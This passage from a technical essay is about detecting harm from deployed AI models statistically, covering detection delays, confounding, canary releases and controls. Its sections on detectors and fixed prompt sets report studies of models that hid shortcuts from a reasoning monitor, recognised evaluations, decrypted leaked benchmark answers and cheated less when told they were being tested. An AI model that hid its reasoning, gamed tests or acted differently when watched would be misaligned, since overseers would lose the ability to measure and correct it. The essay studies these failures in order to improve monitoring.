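Most of the faults in this section, such as poor programming advice, would not be serious enough to trigger either reporting deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the materialization of a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the incidents California covers.

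The dates of the 2025 routing bug still show how the rules would work for a fault that did qualify. If the developer discovered it on 4 September, the day of the first fix, the report would be due by 19 September in California, 45 days after the bug began, and by 7 September in New York, 33 days after it began. The New York deadline would be earlier if the developer already reasonably believed in late August that an incident had occurred. Under both laws, a developer with a weak monitor discovers incidents later and its reports are due later, so the deadlines give it no incentive to improve the monitor.

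### Which delays a better test can shorten

There is a mathematical limit to what a better test can achieve with the same data. Halme and Koivunen give a result that T. L. Lai proved: when the average run length γ is long, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

ln γ / I

The quantity I is the average evidence per observation, measured by the log-likelihood ratio. For Poisson counts it equals R ln R − R + 1 per expected event, which is the denominator of the delay rule. If the observations are independent and analysts know the size of the change, the cumulative sum achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay, under a slightly stricter definition of delay.

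A better test therefore shortens the delay from late onset more than any other delay. In the example above, replacing a cumulative count with a change detector roughly halves it. Handling many metrics and new releases better also saves time, because the operator can keep false alarms rare without discarding evidence.

A fault that affects only a small share of requests is diluted in the overall failure count. If a fault triples the failure rate for 0.8% of requests, each expected failure carries about 1/3,000 as much evidence as it would if the overall rate had doubled. No test of the total can make up for that, so the operator needs more informative data, such as counts for each group of servers or flags that reviewers have checked.

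Once the data are good, most of the remaining delay comes from human work. Suppose a fault reaches 16% of requests, so the evidence takes one day to accumulate, while grading takes a week and finding the cause takes another. The repair comes after 15 days. Halving the evidence the test needs would save 12 hours, while grading the answers within a day would save six days.

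## Confounding when the monitored product is an AI model

After an alarm, an operator has to find out whether the model has become more harmful. The measured rate of harm can also rise because different people are using the service, a news story has prompted complaints, something around the model has changed, or the tool that counts harms has changed. Vaccine studies have similar problems, but a vaccine usually keeps the same composition for years, while an AI service can change in several of these ways in one week.

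### Users, news and other updates

Suppose an assistant fails in 0.5% of ordinary chats and 3% of programming tasks, and that programming makes up 20% of its use. The overall failure rate is 1%. If programming grows to 30% of use, the rate rises to 1.25%, even though the model hasn't become worse at either kind of task. With 100 expected failures a day, the delay rule predicts an alarm in about a day and a half.

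Changes in what users ask can have a large effect on how often a model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. GPT-5.4's rates differed by a factor of up to about 2.5 between conversations from its own deployment and those from the deployment of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Because the model was the same, the difference came from what people were asking, apart from some random error in the rarer categories. A real increase of that size would raise an alarm after about six expected events.

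The operator can correct for a changed mix by calculating the expected count separately for each kind of task, much as vaccine analysts do for age and sex. In the example above, the expected rate would rise to 1.25% too, and there would be no alarm. WATCH, the reweighting monitor described earlier, makes a similar correction automatically. Neither approach can provide a normal failure rate for a new kind of use.

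Publicity mainly affects measures that depend on complaints. If users normally report one failure in 50 and a news story leads them to report one in 25, the number of reports doubles, as it would if the model failed twice as often. Grading a random sample of conversations avoids most of this problem, although some users will try to reproduce the fault they read about and add real failures to the sample. Dismissing complaints after bad publicity would still be a mistake, because users noticed the Claude Code faults before the company's evaluations detected them.

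Operators also change much more than the model. Abraham and Bucknall list the instructions that precede every conversation, safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, routing and the amount of computation per answer, all of which can alter a service's behaviour while the model's weights stay the same. If three such changes go out on the same day as a new model, comparing the failure rate before and after measures only their combined effect. The harm may be real, but restoring the old model might not fix it. An operator can separate the effects by switching each change on or off at random for each user. Three changes give eight combinations, and every user contributes to the estimate for all three.

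Outsiders may not know when a model changed. Only two of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a central list of which dated version each general model name currently refers to.

Users also adapt to the model. If people learn which tasks a model does badly and stop asking for them, the failure rate falls even though the model hasn't improved. If a new model is better, they may give it harder tasks, and the rate can rise. Attackers share phrasings that get past a safety filter, so harmful replies can become more common months after the last update.

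### When the detector changes

An operator who replaces a harm classifier can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations and measure the difference. If the classifier stays the same but the model's output becomes less revealing, the change is harder to notice.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case from training at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

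A monitor based on the model's reasoning would have shown an improvement, but the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. Even a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would therefore have shown a 10% fall.

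The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A less sensitive monitor also delays the detection of real harm. If the true rate of shortcuts doubles while the share the monitor catches falls from 88.8% to 63.6%, the measured relative risk is only 1.43. By the delay rule, an alarm then takes about 55 expected events instead of 12.

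This problem may become more common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests by the institute indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One safeguard is to judge some tasks by the finished work alone, so that the count does not depend on the model's stated reasons.

### When predictions change the outcome

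Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need to return within 30 days. Of 100 patients it labels high-risk, 60 would return if the hospital did nothing. Because of the label, doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for all 100, which halves their risk. Only 30 patients return, so the high-risk label appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 60%, although the model has not changed. This is an example of performativity, in which acting on a model's output changes the outcome that analysts use to judge the model.

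Machine-learning researchers adopted the term in 2020, but statisticians had described a related problem with diagnostic tests by 1983. A test's result can determine whether a patient gets the more thorough examination needed to check that result.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared six designs for monitoring a readmission model. In their example, doctors choose between a follow-up appointment after five days and ordinary discharge, and the model predicts the patient's risk under each choice. The designs use one of three criteria:

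- **Average accuracy.** Among patients labelled high-risk, and among those labelled low-risk, the share whose outcome matches the label must stay above a limit.
- **Accuracy in subgroups.** The same must hold within each group of patients that the analysts specify in advance.
- **Confidence.** The predicted risks must not be more extreme than the true risks, beyond a small tolerance, for any kind of patient.

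Analysts can test each criterion on data from normal practice or from an experiment that assigns follow-up at random with known probabilities.

The two accuracy criteria require a correction for how doctors choose treatments. Analysts weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient received. Someone who had a 20% chance of a follow-up appointment and got one counts five times, standing in for four similar patients who did not. In normal practice, analysts have to estimate these probabilities, so they must collect data for a period after launch before monitoring can begin. They must also assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. If doctors always follow the model's advice, some patients have no chance of one of the treatments, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data. Doctors are more likely to follow the advice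 every time as the model becomes more accurate.

The confidence criterion avoids the weights by comparing the predicted risk under the treatment each patient received with what happened to that patient.

Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk, starting at the 500th patient, in 12 settings. Every design used a version of Page's cumulative sum with a 10% false-alarm probability over 4,000 patients. A simple chart that ignored the doctors' choices was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to use it. In other settings, the chart was among the slowest.

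Of the six designs, those based on confidence were consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Random assignment sped up detection when the risk rose among patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common in normal practice, but slowed it when the risk rose among the others. It made little difference for the confidence criterion, so Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use that criterion with ordinary data. An alarm would need careful interpretation because it could mean that the model had always been overconfident about some small group. The simulations also could not measure false alarms, since each one included a real deterioration.

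The same effect can occur when an operator blocks conversations that a classifier flags. The operator never learns which of them would have ended in harm, so it can't measure the classifier's accuracy from outcomes. Letting a small random share of flagged conversations continue would solve the statistical problem, but this is acceptable only for minor harms.

Later work on language models avoids part of the feedback by replaying past conversations. Williams and colleagues generate only the new model's next reply, so users cannot react to it. This isolates the model's own behaviour but can miss harms that develop over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, simulating more of the conversation did not noticeably improve their estimates.

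### Choosing a comparator

An operator who wants to know whether an update caused more harm can compare the new version with several things.

| Comparator | What it holds constant | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version's history | Little, unless conditions are stable | Changes in users, tasks, publicity, detectors or other parts of the service |
| The same users before and after the update | Lasting differences between users | Anything else that changes at the same time, and users who leave |
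| A fixed set of prompts | The inputs | Prompts that no longer resemble real use, and models that recognize a test |
| Users assigned at random to the old or new version | Users, tasks, news and other updates, on average | Harms that spread between users, appear slowly or exist in both versions |

The previous version's history is easy to obtain and usually contains many events, but conditions may have been unstable even before the update. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. Changes to the standing instructions during each deployment probably contributed to the variation within deployments.

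Comparing the same people before and after a change works less well for a software update than for a vaccine. People receive a vaccine on different dates, so analysts can separate its effect from that of the season. If an operator updates every user on the same night, anything else that happens that week coincides with the update for everyone. Spreading the update over several weeks lets analysts separate these effects, as long as users do not choose their own dates. Users who leave because the new version is worse are also missing from the later data, which makes that version look better than it is.

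### Fixed sets of prompts

An operator can run the old and new versions on the same prompts, on the same day, with the same grader. This removes the effects of news, user behaviour and changes to the grader. But results on those prompts may not predict what happens in real use.

Old prompts gradually stop resembling current use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehave. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. In the related study by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent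 private conversations.

The set therefore needs new prompts from time to time. The comparison remains valid if the operator runs both versions on each new batch, so that both receive the same inputs.

A fixed set of prompts also has to be very large to catch rare harms. If 100,000 prompts produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three failures per 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear even in a test of a million prompts.

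If the prompts are public, their answers can leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a public test of web research whose answers had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. A rising score on such a test may reflect better access to the answers.

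Models can recognize private tests too. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 5.38% of the records from real use as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of traditional evaluations.

Some evidence suggests that the old and new versions react differently to recognition, in which case the distortion would not cancel when they are compared. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

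| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions | 40% | 87% |

Most of the apparent improvement measured with the line disappears if the new model behaves in real use as it does without the line. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. But Anthropic's audits also suggest that the effect of test awareness changes between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

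Test awareness does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned behaviour, so it partly revealed the purpose of the test. That may be why it had an effect, although the two studies also used different models.

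More realistic tests reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real deployment.

Replayed conversations are therefore a better basis for a fixed set than handwritten prompts, but the surrounding software must also be realistic. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay system and the real service, not from the choice of conversations.

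### Randomized canary releases

A canary release gives an update to a small random group of users or devices before everyone else gets it. Lindon, who helped develop the Poisson test described earlier, explains that companies such as Netflix compare the new version with the old one as data arrive, using tests that remain valid at every look, and abort the release if the new version performs worse. One release may involve hundreds of metrics, such as loading times and playback interruptions. Some companies now also include scores that a language model gives to AI-generated output.

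Random assignment removes most confounding because both groups have, on average, the same mix of users, read the same news and receive the same other updates. If a canary group makes up 5% of use and the update is harmless, about 5% of failures should come from that group. A news story that doubles complaints in both groups leaves the share at 5%. If the update multiplies the failure rate by R, the canary group's expected share becomes

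pR / (pR + 1 − p)

where p is its share of use. For p = 5% and R = 2, the answer is 9.5%. The test only has to detect a change in this share, so it needs no historical baseline.

Releasing an update to a canary group first makes the alarm slower. Suppose again that the operator grades 10,000 requests a day and normally finds 100 failures. If an update that doubles the failure rate goes to everyone and the baseline is exactly right, the delay rule gives an alarm after about three hours. If the update goes only to a 5% canary group and requests are graded in proportion to use, the alarm takes about two and a half days. The operator can shorten this to about 13 hours by grading equal numbers of requests from the two groups. Because only 5% of users have the faulty version during those 13 hours, the update causes less than a quarter of the harm it would cause in three hours of full release.

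The operator should assign users instead of individual requests, since otherwise one conversation could pass back and forth between versions.

Randomization does not help when the harm falls on people other than the user. Suppose a new version writes twice as many convincing scams and the victims are spread evenly across both groups. If the new version handles 5% of use, the number of victims rises by 5% in each group, so the comparison shows no difference. If the operator can trace scams to the conversations that produced them, counting them that way would reveal the problem. For harms within a workplace or a circle of friends, the operator can assign whole groups of connected people to the same version. This leaves fewer independent units to compare, so detection takes longer.

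Slow harms appear only after the canary period ends. Security flaws in generated code may stay hidden for months, and emotional dependence on a chatbot may take as long to develop. Keeping a random group of users on the old version for a year would allow a longer comparison, but the operator would have to maintain that version and withhold any improvements from those users.

A canary release also can't reveal a harm that is equally common in both versions, and it can miss small increases that accumulate over several releases. If each of ten releases raises the failure rate by 3%, the last version fails 34% more often than the original. Detecting one 3% increase would take about 10,000 expected failures, or more than three months in the example, even with a perfect baseline, so each release would probably pass. To catch the accumulated rise, the operator needs to compare the service with an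 absolute limit, as some of the betting tests do, or with a much older version.

Random assignment also does not correct for a detector that works differently on the two versions. If the versions in a canary release differed as Google's model did between the start and end of its training run, the new one would take 26% more shortcuts but mention 10% fewer in its written reasoning. A monitor based on that reasoning would make the more harmful version look safer.

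### Negative controls for AI metrics

Vaccine researchers measure systematic error with outcomes that the vaccine cannot cause. An AI operator could do the same with metrics that an update cannot affect but that share some of the same sources of error:

- **Harm flags on each new user's first message.** The user writes it before seeing any reply, so a change in the flag rate must come from the users or the classifier.
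- **Complaints about billing or login problems.** These may rise when publicity makes people readier to complain.
- **Harm flags on a stored set of old replies.** The replies never change, so any difference comes from the classifier.
- **Differences between two random groups that both use the old version.** Software companies call this an A/A test. Differences larger than chance allows point to faulty assignment or to events that come in clusters.

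With enough controls, an operator could apply empirical calibration, as the vaccine researchers did. Repeating the calibration at every release would show how much the metrics usually move when nothing relevant has changed.

It is unclear whether anyone has calibrated AI metrics in this way. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that biased feedback and delayed labels limit what a monitor can establish, but this does not measure the bias. Williams and colleagues come close to a negative control when they compare GPT-5.4's replies in replayed conversations with the same model's replies in real use. The true ratio should be 1 for every category, so any difference beyond chance is an error of the method. They used the comparison to investigate why their forecasts failed and found that the replay system was the main cause of the largest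 errors.

To expose the problem in Google's training run, an operator would have needed positive controls, which are cases known to be harmful. Negative controls would have missed it because none of the metrics above depends on how openly a model describes its shortcuts. For positive controls, the operator could set tasks in which the finished work shows whether the model took a shortcut, then measure what share of those shortcuts the reasoning monitor catches. If that share falls from 89% to 64% after an update, the monitor has become less sensitive, and the operator can correct the count.
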